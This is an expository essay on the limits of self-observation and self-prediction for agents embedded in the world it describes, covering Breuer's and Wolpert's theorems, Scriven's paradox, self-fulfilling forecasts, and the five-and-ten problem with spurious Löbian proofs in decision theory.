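Anyone who follows the instruction produces exactly the text above. The phrase appears once as an instruction and once as the material it works on, so the text doesn't need to contain an endless series of nested copies.

The physicist Karl Svozil applies this to physical systems in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016). He proves that a deterministic system can contain a complete formal description of itself if it can perform universal computation, meaning that it can run any program. He uses the recursion theorem to obtain a program that prints its own code number whatever its input.

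Svozil notes that the proof gives the system no way to discover its complete theory, and that no general method can infer a system's rule from its behaviour. He sketches the reason in *Physical Unknowables*. For any method of guessing, we can build a system that follows one rule until the method settles on it and then switches to another. Even a system that has its complete theory does not know everything the theory implies. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the result if both sides play perfectly, but nobody knows that result. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than the world might similarly know the true physics and the initial conditions, but work out the consequences only very roughly. They add that this differs from the usual Bayesian sense of knowing, in which an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

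The size argument is stronger when applied to a description of the world's present state. A program's source code stays the same while the program runs, but the contents of the computer's memory change. Suppose a computer has 10 bits of memory and uses 4 of them to describe all 10. The memory has 1,024 possible states, but the 4 bits allow only 16 descriptions, so most states have no description of their own. Writing a description also changes the memory, which may make the description out of date. Svozil mentions Karl Popper's comparison with Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes far longer to write about each part of his life than he took to live it.

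### What an observer cannot distinguish

The philosopher Thomas Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it evolves deterministically or by chance.

Let $s$ be a state of the whole system and $R(s)$ the state of the observer within it. Anything the observer has learned must be recorded in the observer, so the record depends only on $R(s)$. If $R(s) = R(s')$ for two different states $s$ and $s'$, the record is the same in both, and the observer cannot tell which is actual. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) states the theorem in roughly this form and adds that at least one such pair exists for any nontrivial observer and surroundings. It calls this obvious in the classical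 case, because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

For example, suppose the world consists of a lamp and a sensor, each of which is either on or off. A working sensor is on exactly when the lamp is on, but the sensor's state doesn't show whether it is working. If the sensor is on, the lamp may be on, or the lamp may be off and the sensor broken. A technician could tell these two states apart by looking at the lamp and the sensor together, but Breuer's theorem then applies to the technician and any system that includes her.

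The theorem assumes that the world can differ in ways that don't show up in the observer. If every difference did show up, there would be no two states for the observer to confuse. A fractal that contains a miniature copy of itself is like this, because the copy determines the rest. A real observer's state doesn't seem to determine the state of its surroundings in this way. The theorem also concerns only present states, and a record made later may show what state the observer was in an hour ago.

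For quantum mechanics, Breuer also concludes that observers cannot measure the EPR correlations between themselves and an outside system. These correlations, named after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, are facts about a pair of systems that are missing from separate descriptions of each system.

Breuer's theorem is compatible with Svozil's self-description. An agent might carry a complete and true description of the laws and the initial conditions. But if the rest of the world could have been different while the agent stayed the same, there is another possible world in which the same agent carries the same description and it is false. So an observer inside the world cannot check all of such a description.

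The states in each of Breuer's pairs differ only outside the observer, so the observer might still be able to know its own state. Aerts (2018) argues in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* that it cannot. He models an observation as an interaction that leaves the observer in a state indicating "yes" or "no". An observer in a given state tests a property perfectly if it reaches the right answer whatever state the observed thing is in. Aerts also assumes that an observer who can test a property can test its opposite by swapping the roles of "yes" and "no".

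The contradiction comes from a diagonal argument. Call a state contrary if an observer in that state would answer "no" when observing itself. Suppose that an observer in state $m$ can test perfectly for contrariness. When it observes itself, it should answer "yes" if and only if $m$ is contrary. But $m$ is contrary if and only if the observer answers "no". So no observer in any state can test perfectly for contrariness. Aerts identifies a state with the collection of properties that a system has in that state, and concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. This strong conclusion rests on a rather special property, which concerns the observer's own answers. The argument gives no reason to think that, for example, a robot's battery gauge is inaccurate.

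Svozil's argument about self-inspection is more physical. He calls observers inside the world intrinsic observers. An intrinsic observer and the object exchange information in both directions, so the line between them, which he calls the cut, is a convention. We tend to call one side the measuring apparatus because it is larger, more classical and connected to someone conscious.

Svozil supposes that measuring a property always changes it. In his model, a function $\delta$ sends each possible outcome to a different one, so it has no fixed point. As with negation in Lawvere's lemma, it follows that there is some self-inspection that none of the available measurements can perform. In classical physics, an observer could make the disturbance arbitrarily small. Svozil's example is a very light pendulum observing a very heavy one coupled to it. Quantum mechanics sets a lower limit, because the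 observer and the object have to exchange at least one quantum. Still, the assumption that every outcome changes is a strong one, since an ideal quantum measurement gives the same result when repeated immediately.

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves a theorem that severely restricts self-observation, self-representation and self-control in a generic model of physical interactions. It also finds that adding capacity to a "meta-level" component, which monitors the rest of the system, does not remove the restriction, even in principle.

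### Wolpert's inference devices

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, often called Laplace's demon, that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) addresses whether it matters if the demon is part of the universe it predicts, using a single definition that covers observation, prediction and memory.

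Let $U$ be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Everything that happens in the universe is a function of the history $u$, including what a measuring device does. Wolpert describes a device by two such functions:

- $X(u)$ is how someone has set up the device, including the question it is to answer.
- $Y(u)$ is its answer, 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

Let $\Gamma(u)$ be the quantity of interest, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device weakly infers $\Gamma$ if, for every value $K$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $K$?" In symbols, there is an $x$ for which

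$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y(u) = f_K(\Gamma(u)),$$

where $f_K(\Gamma)$ is 1 if $\Gamma = K$ and −1 otherwise.

No device weakly infers everything. Let $\Gamma$ be the device's own answer $Y$, and let $K$ be −1. The question is then "Will your answer be no?", and a correct answer would need $Y(u) = -Y(u)$, which is impossible because $Y(u)$ is either 1 or −1. Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) calls this limit on devices the first demon theorem. It also considers a second demon, which Laplace could build to infer whatever defeats the first, but the theorem applies again to Laplace and all his demons taken together as one device.

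The same paper also proves that two devices cannot weakly infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If the first is set up to answer "Is the other's answer yes?" and the second to answer "Is the other's answer no?", then both can be right only if $Y_1 = Y_2$ and $Y_2 = -Y_1$. That would mean $Y_1 = -Y_1$, which is a contradiction. Inference in one direction is still possible, as it was with Ann and Bob's beliefs.

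Wolpert's proofs require only that the device be part of the universe it makes inferences about. They do not rely on chaos, quantum indeterminacy or any limit on computing power, and the results would hold even for a device with an oracle. But the theorem guarantees only that there is at least one quantity a given device cannot infer, and in the proof that quantity is the device's own answer. A demon that could answer every other question would still be remarkable, and Wolpert says only that Laplace was wrong in a "limited sense".

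These proofs rely on the modeller's view from outside the world to show what a device inside it cannot do. The set $U$ contains entire histories, each including the device. Wolpert also defines the information one variable carries about another by what a scientist external to the device could infer from it.

### Scriven's paradox

Wolpert's device fails when the quantity in question is its own answer. A forecaster can have the same problem with something ordinary if the outcome depends on the forecast.

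In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a person who wants to defy anyone who predicts his choice. He has the same information as the predictor and the same ability to reason from it, so he works out the prediction and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, even if the world is deterministic.

The paradox doesn't need a human being. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a forecast of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other. If $f$ takes each forecast to the outcome that follows it, then

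$$f(\text{red}) = \text{green}, \qquad f(\text{green}) = \text{red}.$$

A correct forecast would be a fixed point of $f$, and $f$ has none. Ismael calls the box a counterpredictive device. It is easy to build and works deterministically, so determinism doesn't rule it out. Yet determinism also seems to allow what she calls a natural oracle, a part of the universe that predicts all future events from its knowledge of the past. What happens if the oracle has to give its forecast to the box?

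Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish two kinds of predictability. External predictability means that an observer outside the universe could predict everything in it from the initial state and the laws. Embedded predictability means that some part of the universe could do so. They argue that determinism implies external predictability but not embedded predictability.

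Their example is a voter who has to choose 0 or 1 in a referendum. A predictor inside the universe prints its prediction $P$ on a slip of paper, the voter sees it, and then the voter takes the opposite action $A$. In a deterministic universe with initial state $U_0$, two functions $g$ and $h$ settle both events:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0).$$

An external observer's prediction $P^*$ is not an event in the universe, and it is correct if $P^* = A$. That gives three equations for three unknowns, which she can always solve. The embedded predictor needs $P = A$, but the initial state already determines both $P$ and $A$. That gives three equations for two unknowns, which may have no solution. The contrary voter makes $A = \text{not-}P$, so the predictor would need $P = \text{not-}P$.

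Nothing contradictory happens in such a universe. Suppose the predictor prints 0 by default when it finds no solution. The voter then chooses 1. Everyone, including the predictor, can work this out beforehand, but the predictor still cannot announce it, because if it printed 1, the voter would choose 0.

Rummens and Cuypers think that Scriven overlooked the external observer. Scriven argued that the information available must imply either a false prediction or none at all. But the full initial state does imply what the voter will do. The embedded predictor has difficulty because drawing this conclusion and announcing it is a physical event with its own effects. The voter could not defy the external observer, because her prediction leaves no trace for him to find, and the only way to work out $P^*$ is to work out $A$. Doing the opposite of $P^*$ would therefore require him to do the opposite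 of what he actually does, which is impossible.

Several earlier writers thought the outcome depends on who calculates faster. The predictor might secretly revise its forecast, the voter might anticipate the revision, and so on until one of them ran out of time. Rummens and Cuypers rule out this race by fixing a time for the prediction that leaves the voter long enough to react, since a forecaster who may wait until the voter can no longer respond is hardly predicting anything.

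None of this affects most forecasting. An astronomer's calculations have a gravitational effect on Jupiter, but she can safely ignore it. Ismael makes much the same point about guessing the winner of an Oscar or predicting the tides in New Zealand, and contrasts these with published election forecasts, which affect who turns out to vote.

### Three explanations of the failure

Ismael agrees with Rummens and Cuypers that the forecast interferes with the event. She adds an explanation of why determinism doesn't provide a natural oracle in the first place. Take any collection of past events in a Newtonian universe. The laws allow another universe with all of those events and one more object, whose force changes what happens next. The past events settle the future only if they are the only ones there are, and no part of the universe could ever establish that. In special relativity, an event even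 slightly in the future can depend on regions from which no signal has yet reached the predictor. (Ismael also draws conclusions from this about whether the future is open.)

Rummens and Cuypers instead grant the predictor unlimited information and computing power, and argue that it fails anyway. They seem to be right about the box, since a forecaster can know everything relevant about a box on a well-shielded table and still be unable to announce the right colour. Ismael agrees that a predictor can fail even when it is missing no information. She uses the limits on information to answer a different worry. If perfect predictors were possible, it would take strange coincidences to prevent a contradiction, like the banana peel on which the time traveller always slips before he can kill his grandfather. The default prediction suggests that no coincidence is needed, because the universe can contain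 a wrong number on a slip of paper. That reply works only if a predictor can know the future without being able to announce it correctly, but the oracle in Ismael's puzzle is supposed to do both.

Victor Gijsbers, in a later article in *Erkenntnis*, offers a third explanation, which traces the paradox to the halting problem. The physicist Seth Lloyd had already used the halting problem to explain why people cannot foresee their own decisions. As Ismael reports his argument, no general technique can determine whether a decision-maker will reach a decision at all, and in general, predicting the decision takes a calculation at least as complex as making it. Svozil similarly argues that because some physical systems contain universal computers, a method that predicted everything about such systems would also determine which programs halt, which no general method can do.

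Ismael rejects this explanation because an agent who simulated her decision and learned the result could then do the opposite, even if the halting problem were solvable. Svozil himself notes that a system's step-by-step evolution can be perfectly computable, and that the undecidable questions concern its behaviour over unlimited time. The box, by contrast, flashes a moment after it gets the forecast, and its complete rule has two lines.

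We can compare the explanations by giving the predictor a halting oracle. The oracle doesn't help against the box, which only has to read the forecast. It can help in Scriven's original story, where the prediction is secret and the contrary person has to work it out. If he can compute only what an ordinary program can, he may be unable to reproduce the prediction, which could then be correct. So computational limits matter only when the prediction is secret. Both versions share the diagonal step with Turing's proof.

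### Forecasts that survive publication

Rummens and Cuypers write the general condition for a correct revealed forecast as $P = f(P)$, where $f$ takes each forecast to the outcome it leads to. They regard the cases with a solution as exceptional. This seems too pessimistic even for a choice between 0 and 1. There are four functions from these two values to themselves. One always gives 0, one always gives 1, one leaves the forecast as it is, and one reverses it. Only the last has no fixed point. With $n$ options, the share of functions without a fixed point is

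$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n,$$

which is a quarter for $n = 2$ and never rises above about 37%.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Their result applies to quantities that vary continuously, and it assumes that the reaction is also continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome.

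Suppose the forecast $F$ and the outcome $f(F)$ are both shares between 0 and 1, such as the turnout in an election. Because the outcome must stay in that range, the difference $f(F) - F$ is at least zero when $F = 0$ and at most zero when $F = 1$. Since the difference changes continuously, it must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several quantities at once if the possible values form a closed, bounded region that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

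For example, suppose that people are less inclined to vote when they expect a high turnout, and that

$$\text{turnout} = 0.8 - 0.5 \times \text{forecast}.$$

A forecast of 80% leads to a turnout of 40%, and a forecast of 40% leads to a turnout of 60%, so both are badly wrong. The correct forecast satisfies $F = 0.8 - 0.5F$, so $1.5F = 0.8$ and $F$ is about 0.533. If the pollster announces a turnout of 53.3%, 53.3% of people vote.

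This fixed point is also stable. Suppose the pollster doesn't know the formula and at each election publishes the previous turnout as her new forecast. Starting from 80%, she gets 40%, 60%, 50%, 55%, 52.5% and so on. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 53.3% from the one before, and half as far away. Stability depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. If turnout were 1.1 − 1.2 × forecast, cut off at 0 and 1, the correct forecast would be 50%. But a forecast of 60% would lead to 38%, then 64.4%, then 32.7%, and the errors would grow. A pollster who knew the formula could still announce 50% at once and be right.

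The turnout example and the contrary voter differ mainly in the number of people. One voter either votes or stays at home. If a million voters are each put off by a slightly different forecast, turnout changes almost smoothly as the forecast changes, so some forecast will be very nearly right. If the same forecast put them all off, turnout would jump at that point, and there might again be no correct forecast.

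When people react to a forecast, more than one forecast can sometimes be correct. A report that a sound bank is about to fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, which makes it fail, but a report that it will survive can also come true. In an extreme case from Ismael, a would-be oracle is asked, "Is the answer you are about to display 'yes'?" Either "yes" or "no" would be true, so the oracle can choose whichever answer has the effects it prefers. She thinks an agent's prediction of its own choice works in much the same way. When several forecasts would come true, accuracy gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one of them, and the forecaster's choice helps determine what happens. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about powerful predictors. If an agent acts as predicted, a predictor can control it by choosing what to tell it, although the agent can decide in advance how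 it will respond to each prediction.

Their road crew looks at each map of the unfinished road and builds a different route, so no map can be a correct forecast. If the only choices are a northern and a southern route, the crew is a larger version of Ismael's box. But suppose the road can cross a ridge at any point between the ridge's western and eastern ends. If the crossing point depended continuously on the map, some map would be right. The crew can therefore disprove every map only if its reaction jumps somewhere. For instance, it could build at the eastern end whenever the map shows a crossing in the western half, and at the western end otherwise. Two maps that show crossings a metre apart, on either side of the middle, would then lead to crossings at opposite ends of the ridge.

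The result also depends on the shape of the set of possibilities. If the crew has to place an exit on a circular road, it can always build directly opposite the point marked on the map. This reaction is continuous, yet it makes every map wrong. The mapmaker can be right only by keeping the map from the crew. Demski and Garrabrant draw the same conclusion about an agent that always does the opposite of any prediction it hears. Either the predictor is inaccurate, or it doesn't share its prediction with the agent.

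## What goes wrong when an agent treats its own choice as a fact about the world?

A predictor can stay right about a contrary agent by keeping its forecast secret, but an agent that predicts its own choice can't hide the prediction from itself. This can cause trouble even for an agent that isn't contrary and simply wants more money, since it may reason validly from true facts about itself and end up with less.

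### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent, A, and its universe, U, as two short programs. In plain words:

```
A():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y",
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
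    if the search finds such a proof with x greater than y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

The agent and the universe are both programs, and they can refer to each other by the same trick that lets a program obtain its own source code. The universe pays out whichever bill the agent takes, a five or a ten. The agent searches for a proof that taking the five pays more. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, this agent always takes the five, even though the five pays less.

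### Dividing by zero

Agents that use probabilities have a simpler version of the problem. The usual way to evaluate an action is to work out how likely each result is, given that the agent takes the action. For the ten-dollar bill, the calculation is

$$P(\text{get } \$10 \mid \text{take the ten}) = \frac{P(\text{take the ten and get } \$10)}{P(\text{take the ten})}.$$

If the agent already knows that it will take the five, the fraction for taking the ten is 0/0, which has no value. An agent that knows it will take the ten can't calculate the value of taking the five either, so although it chooses correctly, it can't calculate why the ten is better.

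Not knowing its own action would protect the agent, but standard Bayesian theory mostly rules this out. It assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. What a program returns is a logical truth, so an agent that knows its own source code already knows what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent without logical omniscience may still work out its own action.

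One could also stop defining conditional probability by this ratio, which the philosopher Alan Hájek has long argued against. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), he points out that the probability of a proposition given itself should be 1, even if the proposition has no probability of its own. An agent could follow him and treat conditional probabilities as basic. It would then have some value for the bill it doesn't take, but the laws of probability don't ensure that this value is right. For example, the agent might be certain that taking the ten would get it nothing.

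### The spurious proof

The proof-searching agent reaches exactly that verdict. Let $P$ be the sentence

$$(A() = 5 \rightarrow U() = 5) \;\wedge\; (A() = 10 \rightarrow U() = 0).$$

The second half, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", is true if the agent doesn't take the ten, even though the universe pays $10 to an agent that does. In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So when A() isn't 10, "if A() = 10 then …" is true whatever follows "then".

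Now let the agent's formal system reason about the two programs. As before, $\Box P$ means that $P$ is provable.

1. Suppose $\Box P$.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$. Since $x$ is greater than $y$, the agent returns 5, so $A() = 5$.
3. The universe's program then gives $U() = 5$, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
4. Since $A() = 5$, it is false that $A() = 10$, which makes the second half of $P$ true.
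5. So $P$ is true. Lines 1 to 4 used only the text of the programs, so the system can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove $P$.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes the five.

Line 6 does the damage. Lines 1 to 5 show only that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and for most sentences this would give us no reason to expect a proof. Löb's theorem turns the conditional result into an actual proof. (Strictly, $\Box$ has to mean "provable by a proof short enough for the agent to find", and the argument then needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

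Everything the system has proved is true. It can also prove, from the universe's program alone, that if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10. Together with $P$, this implies that the agent does not take the ten, which is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's mistake a spurious counterfactual, since the false verdict about an action is formally correct only because the agent doesn't take that action. More reasoning can't correct the mistake, because it only confirms the proof. Experience can't correct it either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what it pays.

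Checking proofs for errors doesn't protect an agent either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. If that program is malicious, it can mislead the agent with a proof that is spurious but valid.

### How much depends on the order of the search

The agent's program treats the two bills differently: it takes the five if it finds a certain proof, and otherwise takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this was slightly cheating. A fairer program would look for any proof about what the two actions pay, stop at the first one it finds, and choose whichever action pays more according to that proof.

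For this fairer agent, line 2 of the derivation needs more support. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that the agent has to prove both that a proof of $P$ exists and that its search will reach that proof before one that favours the ten. The objection is correct for an agent that stops at the first proof, but it doesn't affect the original program, which keeps searching after it finds a proof that favours the ten.

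Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) identifies the same gap. If an agent could always infer "I will find it first" from "there is a proof", it could use the same steps to prove both that it takes the five and that it takes the ten, which is a contradiction. So the fairer agent is in danger only if it knows enough about the order of its own search. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

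Searching for short proofs first helps in the simple case, because the proof that the ten pays $10 is very short. But if someone rewrites the universe as a long, convoluted program that provably pays the same amounts, that proof has to account for the whole program, while a spurious proof stays about as short as before. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

### Uncertainty about one's own hardware

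People often suggest that no real agent could be certain of its action. It might know its source code perfectly, but not whether its hardware will run the code correctly. Every action then has positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that a well-defined answer can still be a bad one. In their example, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but it would then be insane, which would have many bad consequences. Suppose the left path is worth 5 to the agent, and the right path is worth 10 to a working agent and 0 to a damaged one. If the agent goes right only when damaged, the expected value given that it goes right is 0, however small the chance of damage. A working agent therefore always goes left, which keeps its estimate accurate. Uncertainty doesn't reliably prevent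 the logical version of this error either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still follow the usual spurious reasoning within that 95%.

### Forced exploration

The agent in the cosmic-ray example lacks evidence of what happens when a working agent goes right. A designer can supply it by making the agent occasionally take each action at random, a strategy called epsilon-exploration. Suppose an agent faces the two bills a thousand times and takes the less favoured one in 1% of the rounds. Even if it starts convinced that the ten pays nothing, it takes the ten about ten times and gets $10 each time. If its hypotheses allow it to learn from this, it will switch to the ten.

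The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of its next one.

Their objection to exploration uses the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. Suppose the job pays $100 and a guard could steal goods worth $50. A guard who steals once, as a random exploration, gets $150, because the interviewer couldn't foresee the theft or doesn't think a one-off anomaly is worth punishing. The agent therefore learns that stealing pays. But if it steals routinely, the interviewer foresees this and doesn't hire it, so it earns nothing. Exploration shows what happens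 when an agent does something unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it does the same thing routinely.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. An agent can take either a closed box alone or the closed box together with an open box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) writes this as a program that runs the agent twice, first to fill the boxes and then to pay the reward. Suppose the agent usually takes both boxes but explores by taking only the closed box 1% of the time, with separate random numbers in the two runs. The first run then fills the closed box 1% of the time, whatever the agent does in the second. Taking one box earns $10,000 on average, and taking both earns $11,000. The agent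 therefore learns from experience to take both, although an agent that reliably took one box would earn almost $1,000,000. A commenter on Slepnev's post says that, in general, randomising works as intended only if the copies of the agent use correlated random numbers, which is often unrealistic.

### Playing chicken with the universe

The remaining proposal makes the agent contrary towards its own proofs. Slepnev's post sets it out for an agent with a halting oracle, which can tell whether a formal system $S$ proves any given sentence. The central idea, due to Vladimir Nesov, is the first of three steps:

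1. If $S$ proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action $a$, find a payoff $u$ for which $S$ proves "if A() = $a$ then U() = $u$".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

People in this literature call the first step "playing chicken with the universe". In the two-bills example, it blocks the spurious derivation at line 2. Suppose that $S$ proved "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". $S$ also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the universe's program alone. Together these imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, so $S$ would prove that too. By the first step, the agent would then take the ten, and $S$ would have proved something false. So if everything $S$ proves is true, $S$ never proves the spurious sentence. The agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the ten.

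The designer now uses the trick of Ismael's two-light contrary box to keep the agent from knowing its own choice too early. The trick works only because $S$ cannot prove that it works. The proof that it works assumes that $S$ proves only truths, or at least never proves the spurious sentence. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if $S$ could prove that it never proves some particular sentence, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The agent, which reasons in $S$, therefore cannot see that it is safe, though a theorist working in a stronger system can.

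Benson-Tilsen asks whether a less drastic rule would do. His agents also have a halting oracle. For each action, they test the possible payoffs in a fixed order that they know and record the first one that the system proves the action would lead to. He shows that each recorded payoff is either the true one or the first one tested. This is because if the system proves a wrong payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action. Every "if … then" sentence about the action is then provable, including the one the agent tests first.

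The agent's choice therefore depends on the order in which it tests possible payoffs. If it tests $5 first for the five and $0 first for the ten, it takes the five. If it tests $10 first for the ten, it takes the ten. Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance can guarantee the best available result only by testing the highest conceivable payoff first for every action. This amounts to playing chicken. If the system ever proved that the agent avoids an action, it would also prove that the action pays the maximum, and the agent would have to take it or another that seemed equally good.

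Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to deliberately undermine its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also translates poorly into probabilities. The natural version is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal amount. He regards his result as slight evidence that logically omniscient agents cannot avoid undermining their self-knowledge, and therefore as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic.

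His guarantee also assumes that the system can prove each action's actual utility. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where it can't. Action 2 yields a utility of 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

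Peano arithmetic can prove that action 1 gives a payoff of 0. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then there is a proof of "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". Since anyone can check that proof, Peano arithmetic also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that the payoff is 10. But the payoff is 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic has proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the payoff is 0.

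Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, so action 1 would pay 10, but the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. In effect, it already plays chicken over action 1, because if Peano arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take action 1, it would prove every "if" sentence about that action, including the one that makes the agent take it. So a spurious verdict doesn't always come from a proof that the agent will avoid the action. This also counts against Garrabrant's suggestion that the lengths of proofs might separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones, since there is no proof of any length here that the agent avoids action 1, and so none that could reveal the verdict as false.

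### Viewing the problem from outside

Anyone who reads the two programs can see that the agent should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant ask why the answer is so easy for us when it is so hard to build into an agent. They answer that we look at the problem from outside, as dualists. We describe the situation first and then supply an agent, and if one agent does badly we try another. To do this, we must already have divided the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", which they consider most of the work. We can then see how the payoff depends on which agent we put into the hole. The agent can't observe this, because it only ever takes one action.

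One objection is that the puzzle is an illusion. If theorists created the hole when they set up the problem, perhaps there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had taken the other bill, and so nothing for it to get wrong. Demski and Garrabrant accept that they may be fooling themselves about correct counterfactuals. But they reply that calling counterfactuals subjective inventions of the agent doesn't remove the mystery, because intelligent agents in the real world do something when they decide, and it usually works. People who know they will take the ten may have absurd ideas about what taking the five would mean, such as "I'd have to be blind!", but they still rate the five as worse and take the ten. The formal agent has its absurd idea about the ten, so it takes the five and can't discover its mistake. Demski and Garrabrant don't predict that intelligent machines will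 get stuck in this way. They use the example to show that we don't understand how to work out the consequences of actions, even when everything else about the world is known.

The reply seems right to me in substance, though the two-bill example makes it look weaker than it is.

The agent has the universe's source code, in which "A()" marks each place where its own choice matters. It could separate its choice from the rest of the universe, as the theorist does, by working out what payoff the universe program would return if another program replaced "A()". Benson-Tilsen notes that this would give correct answers in his model. Similarly, a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* argues that hiding the agent's source code from its proof system solves the problem, but does so by bringing back a Cartesian barrier between the decision and everything else.

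Nothing in the real world marks which parts of it share the agent's output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may run a program that behaves exactly like the agent but is written differently. An agent that replaced only its own body in the model would conclude that the contents of the closed box are fixed and take both boxes. Benson-Tilsen therefore studies agents that reason about their own output as a logical fact, because such agents can in principle deduce which other parts of the world share it. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, one participant observes that an agent able to find and replace every instance of itself in the world would already have solved the problem.

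This leaves the agent asking what would follow if its program returned something it doesn't return, which is as logically impossible as 7 being even. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such questions counterpossibles and argue that a decision theory for embedded agents needs them. They discuss two approaches, one based on graphical models and the other on proof search.

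The five-and-ten problem is easy for the modeller, who views the agent from outside. The agent gets into difficulty when it uses outside hypotheses, which are complete descriptions of the world that include its own choice as a settled fact. To help, a theorist has to explain how an agent could get from such a description to one that leaves its choice unspecified.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

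Long before anyone wrote these programs, philosophers were arguing about whether a person can treat her own choice as a settled or even a probable fact. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn dismissed as absurd the idea that people assign probabilities to what they control. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends two theses about a person who is choosing among some options. The weak thesis is that she should regard each option as a serious possibility, and the strong thesis is that she should not assign any of them a probability.

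Levi's main argument uses bets. Suppose a woman who is choosing between the two bills can also buy a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the ten. If the ticket costs 90 cents, she should buy it and take the ten, since that earns her an extra 10 cents and the choice is entirely up to her. The same is true at any price below $1, so her fair price is the full dollar. If fair prices measure degrees of belief, she is certain that she will take the ten. Taking the five is then not a serious possibility for her, so by the weak thesis it is not one of her options, and the principle "take the better bill" has nothing left to exclude. Levi argues that the same would happen with every choice, so the only options left would be the acceptable ones and a theory of rational choice would never rule anything out. To avoid this result, he gives up the probabilities that agents assign to their own choices.

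Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that the agent's willingness to buy the ticket and take the ten together doesn't show that she would buy the ticket alone. If she has any doubt about whether she would then take the ten, a ticket at nearly full price is a bad buy. Levi answers that control over her choice rules out that doubt, and that without control she isn't deliberating. This protects the argument, but if the price she would pay depends on what she can bring about, it is a doubtful measure of what she expects to happen. Levi himself says that his conclusion holds only if betting rates and degrees of belief coincide. He and Spohn hold that probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in deliberation, but Levi doesn't claim that they are incoherent.

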